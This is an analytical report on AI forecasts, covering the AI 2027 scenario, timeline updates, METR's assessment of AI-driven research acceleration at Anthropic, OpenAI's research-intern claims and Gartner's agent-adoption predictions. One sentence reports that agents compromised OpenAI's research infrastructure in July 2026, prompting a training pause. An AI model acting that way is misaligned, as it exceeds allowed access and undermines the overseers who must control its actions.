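The biggest surprise was the result on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems in existing software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. Forecasters in a survey about 2025 also overestimated progress, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. OpenAI's annualised revenue exceeded the predicted $18 billion, reaching about $20 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, whereas in the scenario companies reached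 that level in June.

The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, but at 0.66 times the pace predicted in the mistaken graph. Anyone relying on the graph would have concluded that agents were well behind schedule when they were actually on schedule.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. With more data, the authors raised their estimate to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August. They are assessing their own predictions, and the average combines revenue and data centres with the research speed-up that the later stages depend on. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that speed-up to be behind schedule, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

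AI 2027's descriptions were more accurate than its numerical forecasts. As forecast, personal-assistant agents arrived in mid-2025 but struggled to find users, and coding agents quickly became popular. The scenario also included China's government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which did not appear to have happened by August.

### How the dates moved

After the first forecast, the group replaced the superhuman coder with a somewhat easier milestone, the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the latest update, the group focuses on a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather keep than all its human researchers.

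| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (for Kokotajlo, the start of rapid self-improvement) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

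The delay in December 2025 came mostly from corrections to the model, and much less from new evidence. With median inputs, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The first model ignored diminishing returns, so AI that doubled research speed would double the rate of progress forever, even as good ideas became harder to find. It also contained a bug that exaggerated the speed-up in the years before the superhuman coder. Another year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff, one from counting the computing power that experiments need, and one from other changes to the inputs.

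By April the dates had moved most of the way back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's revised task suite. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or about six months at his new pace. The horizon requirement is a judgment, so a good part of his shift came from changing his mind about what the job demands.

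In August the group added two methods, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put it at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and required an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. His final median was six months earlier, because he used the group's full model, in which the doubling time shrinks as AI automates more of the coding, and then moved that model's date one month earlier.

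Coding uplift is a better quantity to extrapolate but much harder to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026, while a METR trial had found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the trial probably underestimated uplift because some developers declined to take part, or left out tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot.

The third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows one way this can mislead. Combined revenue at the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up partly because Anthropic's share of it grew.

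Kokotajlo's forecast date moved later at a rate of roughly two years per calendar year between April and December 2025, then earlier at about five years per calendar year over the next three months. Swings that large would normally count against a method, but these can at least be traced to particular errors and observations, which is more than most published dates allow. They also show that the group's 2025 medians were much less certain than a single year suggests, as did Lifland's December range, from 2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th.

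### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November revision followed a report on how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, from August to October, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

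Part of the evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The method gives each model an ability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness a, and expects a model to score

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the values together puts two models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided that other models were tested on both. The units are arbitrary. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and the October 2024 version scores 134, with an interval from 130 to 139. The gap between two neighbouring models is thus often smaller than the error, so only the trend over many models is very informative.

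Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes unreleased models. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the error in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lewis's objection applies here too, because "twice as fast" depends partly on the choice of scale.

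Using models from all developers, METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR found no bottleneck to progress. Without people, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

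Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions include METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so the published index carries more weight in public debate than it did in METR's own judgment.

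Anthropic's private view was closer to METR's than its public one was. Its public risk report in August said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

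METR's chart of task lengths, which covers public models, offers little support for a recent speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that newer internal models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. One could still argue this from public models alone. If he is right, forecasters who rely on released models will notice a change in pace months late.

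### What a doubled pace implies

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

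They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the original scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The group was right to fix the bug and allow for diminishing returns in its December correction, but if METR is right, it reduced the speed-up too much. That reduction accounted for two of the five years the correction added.

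The group tried several ways of turning the new figure into a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
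| Extending employees' reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

These five are not fully independent. Several start from METR's estimate, and the others use Anthropic's own figures, so an error at one company would affect all of them.

Cotra (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by estimating how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She separates progress into growing compute and better algorithms. Since compute growth did not speed up, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast, and she takes a range of 2 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that output is proportional to √(labour × compute), labour must rise by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, which raises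 her estimate to about 10 times. She stresses that this means each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, a much larger gain than hiring ten times as many people.

Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of about 12 in October, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. This is weak confirmation, because the reports came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Cotra's own figure also depends on the weight given to labour. If labour accounted for a third of the result instead of half, the required increase would be the cube, 8 to 27 times, even before ideas became harder to find. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her most striking claim, superintelligence within a year, is a naive extrapolation that assumes the acceleration compounds.

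Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly. He argues that people inside the companies had been warning of short timelines for some time, and that outsiders should already have believed them. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up, while Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The earlier estimate gives Mowshowitz's argument some support, but insiders' warnings are poor evidence on their own, since companies attract investors and recruits by appearing close to a breakthrough. METR's access to internal data made the claim more credible.

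### Whether computing power will limit the speed-up

Faster research today does not guarantee that research will keep accelerating once AI does all of it, and Davidson (2026) treats these as separate questions in *Updates from METR report*. He now thinks full automation of AI research is much closer than he previously thought, but he has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of a runaway acceleration, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it reaches superintelligence.

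Runaway progress requires a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour produces more effective research, and the research produces more capable AI. Davidson considers the first link much stronger than he had thought and the third a little stronger. Computing power matters for the second link, because ideas are of little use until tested, and tests at scale need chips. Some economists hold that progress can go no faster than its scarcest input. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in compute counts against that strict view, though the limit could still appear later.

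Today's evidence can hardly show whether gains in research speed will level off as labour grows. Suppose labour is multiplied by L while compute for experiments stays fixed. If research speed equals √L, tenfold labour gives a speed-up of 3.2 and hundredfold labour gives 10. If speed instead equals 1 ÷ (0.75/L + 0.25), it can never exceed 4, because experiments have to wait for chips. Tenfold labour then gives 3.1, almost the same as before, but hundredfold labour gives only 3.9. The two formulas are therefore hard to tell apart at tenfold labour, which is Cotra's estimate.

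Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, so extra researchers could not discover them without extra chips. Davidson acknowledges that METR's finding that no bottleneck is in sight counts against this, but the details behind that finding are redacted. Even if the loop fails to accelerate, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is already more than society can handle.

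## OpenAI's dates for an automated research intern and researcher

OpenAI's dates are goals for its own work, unlike the AI Futures Project's forecasts of what others will build. In autumn 2025, the company announced that it aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it reached the first goal on time.

### Why a company's target is hard to score

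If OpenAI meets its date for an automated research intern, that will be weaker evidence of foresight than a correct forecast by an outsider, because OpenAI decides how much effort to spend, what "research intern" means and whether it has built one.

OpenAI can put more staff and chips on a goal that is running late, but it can also choose to stop. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily on the same weekend that OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. If OpenAI misses its March 2028 date because it slowed down on purpose, we will learn little about how hard the job was.

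Safety limits do not necessarily slow research, though. In August OpenAI restricted work on its newest model, Astra, and the computing power going to that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

### The announcement of September 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines a research intern as AI that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition immediately follows the verdict, and OpenAI quotes no earlier one, so readers of the announcement can't tell whether it had settled on this wording in 2025.

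The wording is also loose, because "can carry out" doesn't specify a success rate and "under human direction" doesn't limit how much help the agent gets. An agent that completes one in five three-day tasks, with a researcher correcting it every few hours, arguably qualifies.

Most of the measurements OpenAI published alongside the verdict show how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that running time does not measure productivity. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total.

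Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. A smaller but perhaps more convincing sign is that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents produced more in every phase than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output. People set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

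Only one of the measurements comes close to testing the definition. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge from researchers' sessions whether the agent had succeeded, excluding uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks also take a person a day at most, while the definition mentions a few days.

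### Success without human help

On 18 November OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). It used a stricter measure, estimating how often agents complete researchers' delegated tasks without any human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows below.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
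|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows come from fitting METR's logistic curve to each month's pair of success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two ranges. These figures are rough because two points always fit such a curve exactly and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. They suggest that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon barely changed.

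OpenAI's claim to have met its date for an intern is plausible as worded, because its definition allows for help and METR's results suggest that agents complete some multi-day tasks. If the definition had required a system to finish most multi-day tasks alone, OpenAI would almost certainly have missed the date, since agents were finishing only about a third of one-day tasks alone a month after it.

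Success rates varied widely around this average, depending on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of ... research tasks*, writes that agents failed at the second kind of task 75% of the time. This overstates the failure rate, because the 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in.

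OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise since March does not by itself show that the agents improved. For example, if monitoring grew from 30% to 70% of a workload made up of only those two kinds of task, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 63% even if the agents had not changed.

But the figures could also understate progress, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length. In September OpenAI had found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks than before. That makes an understatement somewhat more likely, but nobody outside the company can check this.

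Use of agents grew much faster than their success rate. By October the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400, four times the August figure, though part of the increase may reflect a switch to more expensive models. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. That is a strong endorsement, but the choice was hypothetical.

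### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The writer Ramez Naam used the November data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He also used data on Google employees' use of Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had published in the model card, a document that describes a model and its tests.

For the models that the two companies were using, the 80% time horizons Naam infers from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario overshoots by more, 111 times for OpenAI and 114 times for Google. Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the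 16 minutes in the table above, so his reading of OpenAI's data looks reasonable.

The benchmark side of the comparison is less direct because METR added no models to its chart between May and November, so Naam had to infer horizons for that period from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Such a conversion uses models with both an ECI score and a measured horizon to fit a line relating the score to the logarithm of the horizon. The line then gives an estimated horizon for models that have only a score.

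Rough numbers show how this works. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles 3.3 times a year, so each doubling corresponds to about 14 ÷ 3.3 = 4.2 points. If a model with a score of E₀ has a horizon of h₀, a model with a score of E should have a horizon of

h₀ × 2^((E − E₀) ÷ 4.2)

A model that scores 8.4 points higher should therefore have a horizon four times as long. On this scale, a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 21 points, which is a year and a half of progress.

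### How much of the gap the objections explain

Naam answers the objections that the ECI is a poor basis for the estimate, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in his data, and that some of the tasks were impossible.

The ECI is imprecise. An error of four points, which is common for a single model, changes the inferred horizon by a factor of about two. The choice of index also matters. In an exchange under one of Todd's essays, Claude Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in about two months on Anthropic's version of the index, but it looked on trend after Naam converted the same data to ordinary ECI scores.

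METR's new measurements suggest that the conversion also gives horizons that are too long. By those measurements, the leading 50% horizon was roughly 45 hours in November. An 80% horizon is usually several times shorter. If it was five times shorter, it would have been about 9 hours, a third of the 26.7 hours that Naam inferred for a date eleven weeks earlier. Errors in the index and the conversion together could therefore plausibly explain a factor of two or three, but an error large enough to explain the full factor of 33 would be extraordinary.

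Anthropic's lead cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's internal results with benchmark estimates for the same models. It can affect only the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company. Those are about four times as large, so the lead could account for a factor of at most about four.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has a lead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, notes that Anthropic's speed-up since late 2025 also shows in ordinary ECI scores, and that the company now improves faster than OpenAI. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and much less at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's models might also do better at real work than their benchmark scores suggest, in which case the gap inside Anthropic would be smaller. Anthropic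 has not published data comparable to OpenAI's. It estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, whereas OpenAI measures success on tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger than it sounds, because Naam uses an 80% success rate. People had completed most of METR's tasks before any model tried them. A researcher, by contrast, may ask an agent to fix something that nobody could fix, or forget to give it access to a file it needs. If a fifth of all tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. The table shows OpenAI's October horizon if one removes a given share of impossible tasks from both ranges and refits the curve.

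| Share of tasks that were impossible | Implied 80% horizon | Part of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | None |
| 10% | 26 minutes | A factor of 1.6 |
| 25% | 58 minutes | A factor of 3.5 |
| 40% | 2 hours 25 minutes | A factor of 9 |
| 50% | 4 hours 30 minutes | A factor of 16 |

Some of the gap would remain even if half of the tasks were impossible. It seems more believable that 10–25% are impossible, though OpenAI's published figures are not enough to confirm this. That share and a threefold error in the conversion would together reduce the gap from 33 to between 3 and 7.

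Differences in how OpenAI and METR define a task could account for much of the rest. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own code and work, say, three times as fast, its "two-hour" tasks would count as six-hour tasks on METR's scale. OpenAI also treats any intervention as a failure, even if the researcher stepped in only to save time.

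Real work is also less well defined than METR's tasks and requires more background knowledge, as METR (2026) warned in January in a note on the limits of time horizons. According to the note, developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, so test-makers must build more realistic tasks than AI companies do to avoid overestimating real performance.

Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon does not show how long a job an agent can do unsupervised, but a factor of 33 probably overstates the difference. The effect on forecasts depends on whether the gap is growing. A constant gap of 3 to 7 times would delay a given level of real-world ability by only six to ten months at METR's pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The figures for March and October support this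 at 80% success, but at 50% the internal horizon has nearly kept up.

### What would settle the March 2028 date

OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Like the intern definition, this definition sets no success rate, and it does not even give a task length.

Extended to March 2028, 17 months after October 2026, the internal figures give very different horizons depending on the missing success rate. The 50% horizon, doubling every five months, would reach about 23 hours, or three working days. The 80% horizon is growing much more slowly and would reach half an hour. Research projects often take months, so on either trend OpenAI would need a sharp acceleration or a generous definition of an automated researcher to meet its date. The AI Futures Project expects such an acceleration in 2027.

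A testable version of the goal might read, "On 31 March 2028, OpenAI's agents complete at least half of a random sample of month-long research projects without human intervention, as judged by outside researchers." The exact threshold matters less than publishing it early. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Because Anthropic had published this threshold in advance, Cotra could compare it with METR's findings and conclude that the company had already crossed it, while Anthropic was still saying only that it might be about to.

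OpenAI could avoid the problem of changing delegation by giving each new generation of agents the same sample of real tasks. The sample should include choosing what to work on, which agents hardly do yet. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If researchers in later interviews credited agents with most such insights, that would be better evidence of an automated researcher than any amount of running time.

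Faster progress in the models would be more ambiguous evidence. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, notes that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI has nearly levelled off even though the use of agents has risen about tenfold since July, and takes this as evidence against METR's view that AI is greatly speeding up research at Anthropic. OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, did show a jump in performance around March 2026, which METR analysed in a report on 24 November. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve agents. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human ideas and a stock of unused computing power all at once. This explanation will become much less likely if pretraining keeps improving at the new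 pace through 2027, because the backlog can be used up only once.

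## Gartner's predictions for AI agents in business

Gartner, a research and advisory company, forecasts how quickly ordinary businesses will adopt AI agents. They may do so much more slowly than AI developers such as OpenAI have. In August 2025, Gartner predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would have task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% (Gartner, 2025). Two months earlier, it had predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Its other predictions cover the decisions agents will make at work and the kinds of AI model that businesses will use.

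| Published | Prediction | Starting level | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 40% of generative AI "solutions" are multimodal | 1% in 2023 | 2027 |
| June 2025 | Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | Not given | End of 2027 |
| June 2025 | Agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions | 0% in 2024 | 2028 |
| June 2025 | 33% of enterprise software applications include agents | Under 1% in 2024 | 2028 |
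| July 2025 | Over half of the generative AI models that enterprises use are specific to an industry or business function | 1% in 2024 | 2027 |
| August 2025 | 40% of enterprise applications have task-specific agents | Under 5% in 2025 | End of 2026 |

Gartner sells advice on these subjects to companies that buy or make software, and only clients can read the full reports behind its predictions. Alongside the August 2025 prediction, it told software executives that they had three to six months to settle their strategy for agents or risk falling behind. A year later, according to the Japanese trade site DIGITAL X (2026), a Gartner analyst gave a talk on choosing and using agents, a subject the site linked to the forecast of cancelled projects. Striking predictions are good for Gartner's business, though that doesn't make them wrong. Any software company that follows Gartner's advice and adds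 an agent also helps the 40% prediction come true. But Gartner can't order anyone to adopt agents, whereas China's government has some power to enforce its own targets for their spread.

### What counts as an application with an agent

An enterprise application is roughly any software that an organisation runs for its work, such as a payroll system or a customer database. Gartner published no definition or list with its prediction, so the 40% could refer to products on the market, copies in use or something else. If 40 of 100 products have agents but those 40 have only a tenth of the users, the figure is correct for products but too high for copies in use. It could also be too low for copies in use, since a few large suppliers may have most of the users and their products may have agents.

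Gartner distinguishes assistants, which depend on human input, from task-specific agents, which can carry out a complex task from start to finish. Its example of an agent is a security tool that scans network traffic, assesses threats and starts a response. Gartner also warns of "agent washing", where suppliers relabel chatbots and older automation as agents. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were genuine. A count based on suppliers' own descriptions would therefore be far higher than one based on strict criteria, and neither would show whether customers had switched the agents on.

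The wording also makes the forecast easier to meet. The headline figure is 40%, but the same release also says "up to 40%", which would be true even at 12%. Gartner edited the release ten days after publishing it. The original, which the news site Al Bawaba reprinted, gave the date as "by 2026" and forecast without qualification that agents would bring in about 30% of revenue from enterprise applications. The edited version says "by the end of 2026" and calls the 30% a best case. The original also predicted that almost every enterprise application would have an assistant by the end of 2025, as IT-Online reported at the time. Gartner changed this to "most".

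The August prediction is also hard to reconcile with the one from June, that 33% of applications would include agents by 2028. The June prediction of growth from 1% to 33% in four years means doubling every nine and a half months, while the August prediction of growth from 5% to 40% in sixteen months means doubling about every five months. Perhaps "agentic AI" in June was a stricter category than "task-specific agents" in August, but Gartner quoted the same analyst both times and did not explain the difference.

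### Surveys of companies that use agents

The available surveys count companies rather than applications, and their results depend heavily on how far a company must have gone with agents to be counted. In May and June 2025, Gartner surveyed 360 managers of business software at organisations with at least 250 employees. Of these, 75% were piloting or deploying "some form" of agent, or had already deployed one. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that work without human oversight.

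Fewer organisations have deployed AI agents than have experimented with them. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17% of organisations had deployed agents, based on a survey of chief information officers and other technology executives. The software company Tray.ai adds, in *5 hard truths from the first-ever Agentic AI Hype Cycle*, that another 42% planned to do so within a year. If all of them had done so, the total would now be 59%.

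The consultancy KPMG reports a similar figure. Enterprise DNA, which collects AI statistics, cites a KPMG survey of 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries, in which employees had adopted agents at 56% of organisations in the second quarter of 2026, up from 23% in the first. Adoption probably did not more than double in three months, so part of the rise may come from a change in who answered or in what they took "agent" to mean.

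In October 2025, Gartner found that 81% of marketing technology leaders were piloting or had implemented AI agents. Of these leaders, 45% said their suppliers' agents fell short of the promised business performance.

Research on people who build agents can't show what share of companies use agents either. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) covers 306 agent systems, but its sample could not include companies without agents.

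The 40% prediction has probably come true if a supplier's claim to offer an agent is enough, but probably not if the agent must complete whole tasks that customers rely on. Both judgments are based on indirect evidence, and a proper count of applications could overturn either one.

### How the question changes the adoption rate

The best independent data come from the US Census Bureau, which asks about AI in general. Every two weeks it surveys about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million, and about 20,000 reply. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", which the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts with simple tasks like drafting emails. The bureau then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the adoption rate rose from about 10% to about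 18% (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026).

The new wording also changed how industries compare. Federal Reserve economist Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that it raised reported use by 159% in manufacturing but by only 47% in professional services. A more conspicuous change in October 2026 mattered much less. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old term and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

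The same set of firms can produce very different rates even when the wording doesn't change. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a longer Census questionnaire from the winter of 2025–26. About 117,000 businesses answered it, roughly a tenth of those asked.

| What counts as using AI | Every firm counts equally | Firms count by number of employees |
|---|---|---|
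| The firm uses AI in a business function | 18% | 32% |
| Workers use AI in their tasks | 23% | 41% |

The bottom row is higher partly because employees sometimes use AI that their firm has not formally adopted. The right-hand column is higher because large firms use AI more and employ most people. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but have 56.2% of the jobs. In October 2026, about 23% of firms with fewer than 50 employees used AI, compared with 27.9% of those with 50–99, 33.5% of those with 100–249 and 40.7% of the largest. If every firm counts equally, the average is

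0.95 × 23 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 = 23%

and if firms count by employees, it is

0.266 × 23 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 = 34%

The largest firms add less than half a point to the first total and 23 points to the second.

Surveys of executives show even higher rates of AI use. Allen cites a November 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, in which firms employing 78% of workers used AI. It had 1,032 responses, mostly from larger firms than the Census Bureau reaches, and it counted robotics and autonomous vehicles as AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

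Payments data avoid the problem of wording but have a narrower sample. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, the expense-management company Ramp puts adoption at 46.6%, based on spending by its business customers. Ramp blames the old Census question for the bureau's much lower figures, and the jump in those figures after November 2025 suggests that Ramp was at least partly right.

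A firm that uses agents is using AI, so the Census rate, about a quarter of US firms and two-fifths of the largest, should be an upper limit on agent use. The limit holds only if respondents know what their software does, and in late 2025 about a tenth said they did not know whether their firm used AI. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that adoption statistics cannot show whether agents take part in a firm's work. Records of what the agents did would be better evidence.

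Businesses forecast their own use of AI fairly well when the question is specific. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expectations with what they reported six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% later reported using it. Firms were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected use to grow by more than a quarter but it grew by 14%.

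### Decisions made by agents

Gartner's prediction that agents will make 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028 is harder to check than the others, because it is unclear what counts as one decision. Suppose a company's staff make 1,000 decisions a day, and an agent answers 40 customer messages, making five choices in each, such as whether to offer a refund. The agent makes 17% of the decisions (200 of 1,200) if each choice counts as one, but 4% (40 of 1,040) if each message does.

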